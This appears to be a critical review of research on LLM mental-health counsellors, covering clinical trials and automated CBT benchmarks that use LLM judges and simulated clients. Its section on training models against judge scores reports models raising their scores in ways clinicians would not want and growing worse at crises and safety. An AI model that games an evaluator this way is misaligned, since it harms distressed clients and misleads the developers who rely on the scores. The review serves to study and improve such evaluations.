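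Clients disclosed slightly more after a more empathic turn. A rise of one standard deviation in empathy went with a rise of 0.086 standard deviations in disclosure (β = 0.086), which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in disclosure. Exploration had the same coefficient, so a question like "What did you think the pounding meant?" went with about as much extra disclosure as a sympathetic remark. This is relevant to LLM counsellors that are warm but ask too few questions.

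Empathy was also followed by more sadness, anxiety, fear and depression in the client's words (β = 0.118) and by slightly less enjoyment (β = −0.037). Chen and colleagues suggest that clients feel safer admitting distress to an empathic therapist. If so, a better session may be less pleasant for the client while it is going on.

Rapport in the previous session was unrelated to disclosure (β = −0.003). However, a model rated that rapport from the transcript, as an outside observer would. Chen and colleagues note that clients' and observers' views of the alliance are only weakly related and that clients' views predict outcomes better, so clients' own ratings might have given a different result.

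The therapist's turn came before the client's, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other. Therapists tend to respond warmly when a client has started on something painful, and the client may have been about to say more anyway. The models' scores agreed fairly well with those of trained students (ICCs from 0.60 to 0.81), but no clinicians checked them. The study also didn't measure whether clients who disclosed more got better.

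### The Therabot trial

Researchers have to follow people for weeks to find out whether they improve with an LLM counsellor. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a Dartmouth College chatbot built on a language model fine-tuned on expert-curated therapy dialogues. The trial recruited 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for four more.

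*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a National Elf Service review of the Therabot trial, reports that after four weeks PHQ-9 depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points among Therabot's users and 2.63 among people on the waiting list. After eight weeks the falls were 7.93 and 4.22, a gap of about 3.7 points, or roughly 0.6 of a standard deviation. Anxiety (*d* = 0.79) and concerns about weight (*d* = 0.63) had also improved more with Therabot by the eighth week.

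These differences are much smaller than the figures that drew attention. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by 51% on average among Therabot's users. But people on the waiting list, who did not use Therabot, improved by more than half as many points, probably because many people sign up for a trial when they feel at their worst.

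The trial had no human therapist. Nicholas Jacobson, its senior author, compares its results to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy", but those come from other studies with different patients. Because the control group was on a waiting list, the trial also can't separate the effect of the therapy from the effects of attention, novelty or expecting to feel better. Heinz and colleagues call for an active comparison group and a test against the same amount of in-person therapy.

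As part of the treatment, staff also reviewed Therabot's replies after it sent them and contacted users about inappropriate ones. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct replies, such as medical advice. Users sent about 260 messages each, or more than 25,000 in all, so interventions were rare. But the trial tested a chatbot monitored by staff, and most people use chatbots without that monitoring.

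### An alliance score close to human norms

Therabot's users gave their working alliance with it an average rating of 3.59 on a short form of the Working Alliance Inventory, which runs from 1 to 5. Heinz and colleagues describe this as similar to scores in outpatient psychotherapy. The outpatient figure is a norm from earlier studies of people who had different problems and had chosen a different kind of help.

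Other chatbots score about as well on this scale. For *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,205 users within five days of their installing Wysa, a mental health app that predates ChatGPT. The users' ratings averaged 3.64. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of reviews, cites an average of about 3.36 for chatbots, with 3.80 for the bond, and describes these scores as close to those for human-delivered CBT.

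Users gave an older app 3.64 after a few days, so Therabot's score of 3.59 is weak evidence that it does what a therapist does. Some users may compare programs with other programs and people with other people. People who dislike chatbots rarely volunteer to use one for weeks, and those who quit an app in the first few days never fill in the questionnaire. The score does show that Therabot's users felt they were working together with it, even if observers found its replies generic.

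### Trials with a human comparison

In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (2026), Huang, Wu and colleagues randomly assigned 90 young Chinese adults with anxiety to a prompted GPT-3.5-Turbo, student peer counsellors, or no treatment. Both treatment groups had hour-long text sessions twice a week for four weeks, and both believed their counsellor was an AI. The ten peer counsellors had completed three months of training.

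Anxiety scores on the GAD-7, a seven-question scale from 0 to 21, fell by 3.57 points with the peer counsellors and 1.94 with the model. The researchers estimate that people notice a change of about three or four points. People using the model improved significantly only in the first two weeks, while those with a human counsellor kept improving to the end.

However, neither group did significantly better than the people who got no treatment when the three people who dropped out were counted as unchanged. Among those who completed the study, the peer counsellors' clients did significantly better than the untreated group (p = 0.009). The published averages imply that all three dropouts were peer counsellors' clients. Since three people were enough to change the result, the trial is too small to settle much about symptoms.

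Clients' own views differed more clearly. On a 75-point questionnaire about how much they had benefited, the peer counsellors' clients averaged 63.7 and the model's clients 54.0 (p < 0.001). In interviews, the model's clients called its style formulaic and some of its questions unproductive, though they liked its convenience and felt less stigma. Huang and colleagues report that clients found the humans better at understanding their point of view, validating emotions and spotting irrational beliefs. A preference for humans can't explain the difference, because all the clients thought they were talking to an AI. The peer counsellors were imitating one, which made some of their replies sound mechanical too.

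The model was old by the time these sessions took place in 2024, so the result may not apply to current models. The analysis was also exploratory and used a subsample from a larger project. But this is one of the few studies in which clients had a whole course with either the model or a human and did not know which.

The program did better in a much larger trial. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks with Kai, to face-to-face group therapy or to a waiting list. Kai is a commercial platform that combines AI conversation with CBT and other exercises, and licensed clinicians review messages it flags as risky. Psychologists led the groups for 90 minutes a week. After 12 weeks, anxiety was 2.17 points lower with Kai than with group therapy.

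This is less impressive given the scores in the team's companion paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), which cover 977 students in what appears to be the same trial.

| Average GAD-7 score | Before | After 12 weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | −0.91 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | +1.18 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | +1.16 |

Kai's users improved by less than a point. Most of their advantage came from the other two groups getting worse, during what Shoshani describes as a period of national stress. Keeping anxiety from rising at such a time is a benefit. But group therapy did no better on anxiety than the waiting list, so outperforming it doesn't show that Kai could match individual CBT. Group therapy did reduce depression compared with the waiting list, and Kai's lead over it was only 0.65 points, which was not significant by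 the researchers' stricter threshold.

Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, reports that students rated Kai and the group therapists as equally warm and professional. Perceived warmth therefore can't easily explain why anxiety changed so differently in the two groups. Shoshani, chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, attributes the difference to Kai's constant availability, since anxiety often rises when no therapist is around. Dolan also reports that Kai's users became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy, which could be a problem for those who need it.

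Within the Kai group, students who felt a stronger alliance used the program more (β = 0.31). The published abstract also appears to link alliance directly to improvement, with a coefficient of −0.58. According to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), the −0.58 links engagement to improvement, and the path from alliance through engagement to symptoms is only −0.18. ReachMD's version fits the arithmetic, because 0.31 × −0.58 = −0.18. So clients who like a program may get better mainly because they keep using it, but it is equally possible that students who were already improving found it easier to keep going.

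### User ratings and recovery with Limbic's software

In Rollwage and colleagues' single-session experiment, clinicians scored the models with the added layer above the therapists, but Limbic describes users' own ratings of the two as "statistically indistinguishable". Users may have been equally satisfied with both, but with only 26 human sessions, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Even if users had rated 100 AI sessions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.4 standard deviations either way.

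Rollwage and colleagues also analysed 19,674 transcripts from 8,920 people who used Limbic's app outside the experiment. Some were members of the public in North America, and others were patients in the British National Health Service (NHS) who used the app alongside therapy with a person. Over about ten weeks, 51.7% of users with the highest exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 32.8% of those with lower exposure.

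This 19-percentage-point gap does not show that the layer caused anyone to recover, because nobody assigned users to high or low exposure. The layer is most active during structured therapy sessions and does little during open conversation, so exposure depends largely on how people choose to use the app. People who work through a full CBT session probably differ in many ways from those who open the app to complain about work.

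Differences in motivation alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose that 60% of highly motivated users recover and 25% of the others do, whatever software they use. If motivated people made up 76% of the high-exposure group and 22% of the rest, the recovery rates would be 51.6% and 32.7%, almost exactly the published gap, even if the layer had no effect. The actual share of motivated users in each group is unknown, and the layer may well have helped, but the published rates alone can't establish whether it did.

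Two other explanations are possible. People who feel better after the first week may be more likely to carry on to more structured sessions, in which case recovery leads to heavier use. And if more of the heavy users were NHS patients, their human therapists may explain some of the recovery. Rollwage and colleagues present the pattern as a dose–response relationship, which in medicine can strengthen the case for a cause. It is much weaker evidence here, because differing degrees of motivation would produce the same steady rise. Limbic could test the effect by switching the layer on for a random half of new users and comparing recovery in the two halves.

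### When clients and observers disagree

Clients and observers can reach opposite conclusions about a session because they know different things. Over-validation is one example. If a chatbot tells Samir to avoid the car park until he feels stronger, he may give it top marks because he feels relieved and has told nobody else about the attacks. He doesn't know what a therapist would have asked. A CBT-trained observer does, and would mark the chatbot down for endorsing his avoidance.

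Clients may also not notice the stock phrases that an observer recognizes after reading many transcripts. Those who use a program for weeks may start to notice them too, which could partly explain why the Chinese participants' early progress with GPT-3.5-Turbo levelled off.

Conversely, Samir may hear a therapist's clumsy remark as exactly right, because it uses his father's word for work or comes just as he is about to change the subject. An observer from another background might see nothing special in it. Elliott and colleagues conclude from their work on empathic reflections that timing, delivery and adjustment matter more than whether the therapist uses a reflection, and the client is often the best judge of all three.

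A client sometimes feels worse after a session that an observer considers good therapy. *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters* describes a therapist's challenge to a client as "clinically consequential but delicate", with effects that may depend on how the therapist introduces it. If a counsellor helps Samir plan to sit in the parked car for five minutes, he may leave the session tense and doubt that the counsellor understands how bad his attacks are. That evening he might rate the session below the chatbot's, then change his mind two weeks later when he can park at work again.

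## Automated benchmarks and their limits

A trial with real clients takes months and can expose distressed people to a bad counsellor. To test a new model more quickly, developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, messages or simulated clients with mostly automated scoring. They can then compare a dozen models under the same conditions with little effort. Whether a benchmark can detect a gap in empathy or cultural responsiveness depends on the task and on who or what scores it.

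### Knowledge of CBT

*CBT-Bench* (Zhang et al., 2024) tests language models at three levels. The first consists of multiple-choice questions about CBT. The second tests whether a model understands CBT's cognitive model. *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025), which reuses this level, reports 146 examples in which the model picks out thinking errors from ten types, 184 in which it identifies whether a client's core belief is about being helpless, unlovable or worthless, and 112 in which it chooses among 19 finer categories of belief. At the third level, the model writes replies to 156 exercises covering ten aspects of a CBT session, and raters compare them with replies written by people.

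Models perform worse on the third level than on the first. They show knowledge of cognitive processes, especially when answering questions, but do worse than mental health experts on most tasks that involve writing a reply, according to the summary by Bedi, Bucur and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*.

CounselingBench is a larger exam, with 1,612 questions from mock tests for American counsellors. The questions cover intake and diagnosis, counselling skills, treatment planning, ethics and core attributes. *Do Large Language Models Align with Core Mental Health Counseling Competencies?* (Nguyen, Taher and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on it, and the best ones passed the minimum standard. In *PsychCounsel-Bench* (2025), which uses another American counselling exam, GPT-4o and even the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored higher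 than a licence requires.

Both of those models date from 2024, so any earlier finding that LLMs lack textbook knowledge of counselling is largely out of date for newer models. Such exams are now little use for telling good models apart, and they were never much use for judging a session. A model could correctly label "I'm falling apart" as catastrophising and still not ask Samir who "they" are.

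### One reply at a time

CounselBench tests something closer to counselling. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) had 100 mental health professionals rate single replies to real people's questions, explain their ratings and mark the relevant passages. The benchmark also includes adversarial questions, written to provoke particular failures.

CounselBench's task limits what it can show about CBT. *CARE-MH* (2026) reproduces a CounselBench prompt that requires the model to write one reply to an online post, "assuming there will be no further interaction". A counsellor who took this literally would have no reason to ask a question. The prompt encourages reassurance and advice, so the replies can't show whether a model would use guided discovery in a longer conversation.

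*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses 610 mental health conversations from the 5,000 in OpenAI's HealthBench, for which physicians wrote the marking criteria. These criteria can reward a model for asking a question that suits the person, but the model writes only the next reply in each conversation.

### Matching a therapist's words

A quick way to score a reply is to measure how closely it resembles what a therapist said at the same point. Bedi and colleagues did this with 17 CBT sessions from YouTube, in which licensed professionals treated clients played by actors. They gave five models the conversation so far and asked for the therapist's next remark. The models were GPT-4o-mini and four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, all small and dated. Letting each model also draw on passages from 26 CBT tutorials made little difference.

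The researchers used several text-overlap metrics, including BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that two texts share. No model scored above 1.31 out of 100, mostly because there are many ways to respond to a client. Suppose Samir's therapist asked, "What did you think the pounding meant?" If a model wrote "Were you afraid it was your heart?", the two questions would share only one word, though the model's is about as good. "What did you think the doctor meant?" would share six of its seven words with the therapist's question but make no sense if Samir had never mentioned a doctor.

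BERTScore avoids part of this problem by using a language model to compare meanings, but the tested models' scores ranged only from 83.5 to 85.8, so it hardly distinguished them. Qwen 7B sometimes switched from English to Chinese mid-sentence, yet it scored best on METEOR, another overlap metric, and on a test of whether replies contradicted the therapist's.

Overlap metrics also don't show whether a reply fits the client. In one session, a client had eaten nothing all day and was worried about exams. Mistral 7B with the tutorials asked what might make it hard to talk to "your father this week", though nobody had mentioned a father in the preceding lines. The reference probably came from a tutorial, because this version of the model received only the last three turns.

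Bedi and colleagues also had GPT-4o score six CTRS items, each from 0 to 6, and used the three EPITOME categories, each scored from 0 to 2. These are the scores for the therapists and three of the models without tutorials.

| | Therapists | GPT-4o-mini | Mistral 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.88 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.53 |
| Interpersonal Effectiveness | 4.35 | 3.76 | 3.65 | 3.76 |
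| Collaboration | 3.18 | 2.24 | 2.82 | 2.24 |
| Guided Discovery | 3.41 | 3.06 | 3.88 | 3.88 |
| Key cognitions or behaviours | 3.53 | 2.47 | 3.06 | 2.71 |
| Strategy for change | 3.29 | 2.12 | 2.71 | 2.35 |
| EPITOME: emotional reactions | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| EPITOME: interpretations | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| EPITOME: explorations | 0.91 | 1.94 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

The therapists scored higher than the models on five of the six CTRS items. On EPITOME, the models expressed more warmth but almost never put into words what the client might be going through. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models lack cognitive empathy, meaning an understanding of what the client feels. Adding up the three EPITOME categories would have led to the opposite conclusion, because GPT-4o-mini's total is 2.28 and the therapists' is 1.28. GPT-4o-mini earned most of its points by asking about feelings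 at nearly every turn, which they consider excessive.

The guided discovery scores are puzzling because Qwen 7B tied for the highest score even though it explored feelings least, while GPT-4o-mini explored them constantly and scored lower than the therapists. Both measures could be accurate, since questions about evidence or alternatives can guide discovery without exploring feelings. But no clinician checked these scores, and one quoted Qwen reply agrees with the client and then offers a general principle: "Absolutely. It's important to base our thoughts and beliefs on reality".

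### Conversations with simulated clients

Since 2025, several benchmarks have tested whole conversations by having a second language model play the client. Clinical psychologists helped design *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025). *CARE-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), *PsychePass* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) and *PsychEval* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draw on Chinese cases. None of the four is limited to CBT.

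| Benchmark | Simulated clients | What an LLM judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| MindEval | 50 invented profiles | Five qualities of the conversation, from 1 to 6 |
| CARE-Bench | 500 profiles from published cases | Alliance, empathy and counselling skills, on clinical scales |
| PsychePass | 100 profiles from a counselling website | Which of two models did better on each of 12 competencies |
| PsychEval | 369 published cases, 6 to 10 sessions each | Counsellor and client, on clinical scales |

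MindEval adds a score for faults typical of AI, such as unnatural or long-winded text and invented facts, which scales for human therapists don't cover. Twelve models averaged below 4 out of 6, and this score was among their lowest. Scores fell as conversations got longer and when the client had severe symptoms.

For CARE-Bench, ten psychologists talked to the simulated clients and wrote about five detailed rules for each one to make it more realistic. Under one rule, a client stubbornly refutes suggestions at first and shows helplessness only later. The models tended to avoid confronting clients who contradicted themselves, and did worst at helping clients change. They also did worse with clients low in agreeableness or prone to strong negative emotion, whom they kept telling to calm down.

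In PsychePass, the client follows a script of 40 to 50 turns with built-in tests. For example, the client may refer back to a quarrel with a brother to test memory. GPT-5.2 ranked first overall, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2 ranked only fifth on empathy, behind PsyLLM, a much weaker model trained for counselling. An overall ranking can therefore hide differences in empathy, the quality that people worry about.

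The ratings rank the models more reliably than they measure the gaps between them. They are Elo ratings, as in chess, and run from 143 for GPT-5.2 to 44 for EmoLLM. Under the published formula, that 99-point gap means GPT-5.2 should beat EmoLLM 64% of the time. But GPT-5.2 won 82% of all its matches, against opponents that were mostly stronger than EmoLLM.

PsychEval extends testing over several sessions, so a counsellor has to remember earlier sessions, adjust the plan and prepare the client for the end of treatment. The published results, however, compare sets of transcripts rather than counsellor models. GPT-5 wrote PsychEval's conversations from case reports, following a treatment plan, and an LLM then rated them far above those in older datasets. In the LLM's ratings, the clients' symptoms also eased from session to session. The treatment plan called for that improvement, so it isn't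 evidence that such counselling would help anyone.

Newer models have already overturned some results. In CARE-Bench, the counselling model CPsyCounX scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on empathy. In PsychePass, its latest version, listed as EmoLLM 3.0, came last of 12, behind every general-purpose model. The general-purpose models at the top of that table are now about a year old. The finding that models avoid challenging a client may hold up longer, since it matches what clinicians noticed in the replayed sessions and the Danish replies.

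### TherapyGym, step by step

Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, built the benchmark closest to the methods that researchers use for human CBT therapists. It works as follows:

1. A language model receives a client profile with a history, a current situation, automatic thoughts and core beliefs. Its instructions are to be hesitant, reveal deeper concerns gradually, and write no more than three sentences at a time.
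2. The model under test receives a short prompt telling it to act as a professional CBT therapist who is colloquial and concise.
3. The two exchange ten messages, five each. The researchers consider this roughly equal to 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy.
4. An LLM judge reads the transcript with the CTRS anchors and scores all 11 items from 0 to 6. It also flags four safety failures: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or serious problems in daily functioning.
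5. A program divides each CTRS score by six, so that 1 is a perfect mark.

In one test, eight models each talked to ten clients, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the conversations. Every model did best on Understanding and Interpersonal Effectiveness, where Gemini 2.0 Flash had nearly perfect scores of 0.95 and 0.92. All eight did poorly on Agenda and Homework.

This looks like the reverse of the usual complaint that LLMs are orderly but cold, but much of it could come from the test. A counsellor who uses one message each for the agenda, feedback and homework has only two left for the client's problem, and the prompt doesn't mention any of those three tasks. When the researchers used software to rewrite the prompt of a small model, Qwen3-4B, its Homework score rose from 0.02 to 0.34, about two points on the usual scale, with no change to the model itself.

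The overall averages ranged from 0.29 for Qwen3-4B to 0.83 for DeepSeek R1. If they cover all 11 items, 0.83 corresponds to about 55 points out of 66, far above the threshold of 40 and above what most trained community therapists achieve in a full session. But five messages, even faultless ones, can't show some of what a score of 6 requires, such as following an agenda for the whole session, so these results don't establish that DeepSeek R1 is the better therapist.

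Two CBT practitioners from the research team also rated 20 conversations by Qwen3-4B and 20 by a version the researchers had trained to score well. The practitioners didn't know which model had produced each conversation. The table shows the averages converted back to the 0 to 6 scale.

| CTRS item | Untrained: LLM judge | Untrained: clinicians | Trained: LLM judge | Trained: clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
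| Agenda | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Feedback | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Understanding | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Interpersonal Effectiveness | 3.5 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Collaboration | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Pacing | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Key cognitions or behaviours | 0.6 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Strategy for change | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Homework | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

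The clinicians agreed that the untrained model's best items were Understanding and Interpersonal Effectiveness, but they scored both about a point lower than the judge did. The two overall averages are nearly identical only because the judge gave lower scores than the clinicians for feedback, pacing and strategy. The totals alone would make the judge look accurate, even though it overrated the model on the two items closest to empathy.

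### How far LLM judges agree with clinicians

To check the judge more thoroughly, Huang and colleagues had the same two practitioners rate 116 simulated conversations by seven models. This collection, TherapyJudgeBench, contains 993 expert ratings in the current version of the paper, compared with 1,270 in the February 2026 preprint. Most conversations had one rater, but both practitioners scored 23 of them.

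The table shows rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A high value means two raters ranked the conversations in a similar order. The prompts for the three LLM judges included examples of each skill.

| CTRS item | The two clinicians | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clinicians | DeepSeek R1 and clinicians | o3-mini and clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Feedback | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
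| Understanding | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.53 | −0.13 |
| Interpersonal Effectiveness | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Collaboration | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Pacing | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Key cognitions or behaviours | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Strategy for change | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Homework | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Claude's average correlation of 0.56 is close to the clinicians' own. On the two empathy items, Claude appears to agree with the clinicians better than they agree with each other, but this comparison is unreliable because there are only 23 shared conversations. The clinicians' true correlation for Understanding could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.84.

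The table omits Guided Discovery and Application of Techniques. The clinicians agreed so little on them (0.23 and 0.35 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance) that the researchers didn't use them to validate the judge. Most studies of live and replayed sessions found LLMs weak at guided discovery, so its benchmark score is the one that most needs checking.

Like any correlation, these figures also don't show whether a judge scores high or low overall. This is a serious weakness for comparing an LLM's score with a human norm or the threshold of 40. When three LLM judges scored the same 30 conversations by untrained Qwen3-4B, their averages were 1.1, 1.9 and 2.6 out of 6. For Pacing, Claude gave 1.1 and o3-mini gave 5.3. All three still agreed that the trained version was better. LLM judges seem much more dependable for ranking two versions of a program than for measuring how good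 either one is.

Huang and colleagues also tested the judge on 133 transcripts of human counselling that others had already labelled as high or low quality. It separated the two groups well, giving the good sessions an average of 0.41 (27 points out of 66) and the poor ones 0.13. Even the good sessions scored far below DeepSeek R1's 0.83, probably in part because the transcripts come from AnnoMI, a collection of motivational interviewing sessions, and a therapist who isn't doing CBT has little reason to assign CBT homework. The test shows that the judge can recognise bad counselling by humans, but not whether it treats humans and LLMs alike.

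Other validation studies found agreement that varied with the difficulty of the comparison.

In MindEval, four psychologists and a judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 60 simulated conversations. Pombal and colleagues call the match between the judge and the psychologists strong. The judge agreed with individual psychologists about as well as they agreed with one another, but the psychologists often disagreed. On Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, average agreement was about 0.27 between the judge and individual psychologists and about 0.24 among the psychologists. Given two models that had talked to the same client, the judge and a psychologist preferred the same one about 66% of the time, and two psychologists did so about 61% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for guessing.

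For CARE-Bench, two psychologists scored 100 conversations, and their "average consistency" with GPT-4o was 0.72. They rated the emotional bond 3.69 out of 5 on average, while GPT-4o averaged 3.87 across all the conversations. This is another small sign that LLM judges score warmth higher than humans do, although the two averages don't cover exactly the same conversations.

PsychePass has the most useful breakdown. Two experienced counsellors chose the better session in each of 30 pairs, and the researchers measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

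| Models in the pair | Judge and counsellors | The two counsellors |
|---|---|---|
| One strong, one weak | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Both weak | 0.75 to 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Both strong | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.85 |

The judge reliably distinguished good models from poor ones, but when both models were good, it agreed with the counsellors much less than they agreed with each other. A developer would face this harder kind of comparison when choosing between the best current models or comparing one of them with a skilled therapist.

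LLM judges can also be biased. In early PsychePass tests, the judge picked the first session 57% of the time and the second 38%, even though the researchers ran each pair in both orders. They fixed this by dividing the sessions into stages and alternating which model came first. TherapyGym's judge, however, didn't give higher scores on average when the researchers added CBT jargon to 320 sessions or when they made the replies longer.

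The judge was less accurate about safety. The practitioners marked 26 conversations as mishandling a risk of self-harm or harm to others. The judge flagged 21 of these, missed five, and raised 31 false alarms. False alarms are tolerable if a clinician checks every flag. The preprint claimed 99% accuracy for safety judgements, but the paper no longer includes that figure.

Automated judges can only be as good as the human ratings they rely on. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of high-risk mental health conversations, trained and calibrated its clinicians on the scoring criteria before using their ratings. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) addresses the same problem for single replies, using expert and LLM ratings of answers from nine models.

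### Training a model to please the judge

Developers can also use a judge's scores to train the model, rewarding it for conversations that score well. Flaws in the scoring then matter more, because the model may learn to raise its scores in ways that no clinician would want.

TherapyGym trained Qwen3-4B with a reward for high CTRS scores and a penalty for safety failures. The model's average CTRS score rose from 0.16 to 0.59 in the judge's ratings and by almost as much in the practitioners'. An outside clinician who rated 20 of the sessions also strongly preferred the trained version. Training without the safety penalty still raised CTRS scores, but the rate of safety failures rose from 0.38 to 0.43, whereas with the penalty it fell to 0.13. Chen and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in PsychePass, where training raised their model's win rate on empathy from 31% to 82% but made it worse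 at handling crises, giving suggestions and respecting ethical limits.

Better scores don't always mean better CBT, either. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples of what their model learned, it tells a client, "You're describing a pattern of catastrophizing". They count this as progress because the untrained model offered only reassurance. But the psychologists who read GPT-4's replayed sessions complained that it, too, named the client's error instead of helping the client find it.

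The researchers also trained a copy of the model to imitate real CBT therapists' remarks. Its average score fell from 0.20 to 0.14, and its Interpersonal Effectiveness score fell by almost half. The small model may have imitated the therapists badly. The judge may also give low scores to the short, plain remarks that therapists make, which would put human counsellors at a disadvantage in any comparison it scored.

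### A good score for a reply that misses the point

Suppose a simulated client, Samir, has already told the counsellor model what went through his mind in the car park. He then writes, "My father never missed a day's work, and I can't even sit in my car." The model answers, "That sounds exhausting, and it makes sense that you feel under pressure. When the pressure builds, what thought goes through your mind? Maybe we can look at the evidence for it together."

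The reply is fluent and kind, and it would do well on a checklist. Huang and colleagues listed observable behaviours for each CTRS item to compare their model before and after training. This reply validates Samir's suffering, uses "we", asks for an automatic thought and proposes looking at evidence, all of which are on the list. On EPITOME, it could earn credit for an emotional reaction, an interpretation and an exploration.

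But the reply would fit almost any client who mentioned stress. It asks for a thought that Samir has already given and ignores his father. A counsellor who wrote "What does it mean to you that he never missed a day?" would clearly match only one item on the list, clarifying meaning, but would learn much more.

A careful judge could still mark the first reply down, since therapists score lower on the CTRS Understanding item if they miss subtler messages. The jargon test doesn't show whether LLM judges do this reliably, because it changed the wording of replies but not their fit with the client. A better test would replace some replies with equally fluent ones from other clients' sessions. If the scores hardly fell, the judge would be rewarding style.

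### Clients who are too easy to help

A simulated client can make a counsellor look better than it is. Two psychology professionals rated CARE-Bench's clients on a scale from 1 to 7. Even with the psychologists' rules, the clients scored about 4.1 for challenging the counsellor, compared with 6.3 for authenticity. Models learn to be agreeable, including when they play clients. An agreeable client may drop an unhelpful belief as soon as the counsellor suggests a better one, so over-validation does little visible harm.

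Simulated clients also tend to say outright what real clients only hint at. The profile states the client's core belief, so the model playing the client has it from the start, whereas Samir might need weeks to put his into words. In TherapyGym, one client says within a few messages, "I felt like they were judging me, like they'd see I wasn't capable." To check realism, a person matched each of 40 conversations to one of ten profiles and got them all right. This proves, as the researchers say, that the clients stay in character. It may also mean that five short messages revealed a good deal about each client, though a detail such as the client's job could have been enough to identify the profile.

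Clients in PsychePass also make the counsellor's task easier by leading the session through its stages themselves, so a counsellor that waits to be told things can do well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that therapists often lead in real sessions.

How the client writes also affects the test. MindEval had ten psychologists play clients and compared their messages with a model's. Without instructions about style, the model wrote almost ten times as much as the psychologists, and a client who supplies that much detail leaves the counsellor very little to ask about. With MindEval's full prompt, the model's messages were closer to the psychologists'.

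A session of five exchanges may end before other faults, such as stock phrases and repeated questions, become noticeable. The YouTube sessions in Bedi and colleagues' study averaged 39 turns. MindEval's scores fell as conversations grew longer, so results from very short ones probably overstate the models' performance.

### Whether any benchmark scores culture

None of these benchmarks reports a separate score for cultural responsiveness. TherapyGym lacks one because it draws on the CTRS, which has none. MindEval comes closest, because its score for ethical and professional conduct includes being inclusive and respectful. But the same score covers professional boundaries, so a counsellor could do well on it without asking about a client's background. PsychePass has a competency called Diversity, but it measures how varied the model's wording is.

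CARE-Bench, PsychePass and PsychEval use Chinese cases, which is valuable in a field that relies heavily on English. Wang and colleagues caution that results from their benchmark may not apply to other languages and cultures. A benchmark set within one culture also rarely tests how a counsellor responds to a client whose assumptions differ from the counsellor's.

About five of MindEval's 50 client profiles describe someone who grew up as a visible minority and was excluded because of race or ethnicity. That is too few to compare models reliably. These profiles also present culture mainly as a source of hardship, whereas Samir may value the expectation that weighs on him.

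PsychePass's planted tests suggest a way to fill the gap. A scripted client could mention a custom, a prayer or a father's attendance record once, in passing, and reveal more only if the counsellor asked. The judge would then check at that point in the transcript whether the counsellor noticed the remark, whether it asked what the remark meant, and whether it assumed something the client hadn't said. A program could easily score the first two, but for the third, developers would need people from the client's culture to write the scripts and check the judge's decisions.
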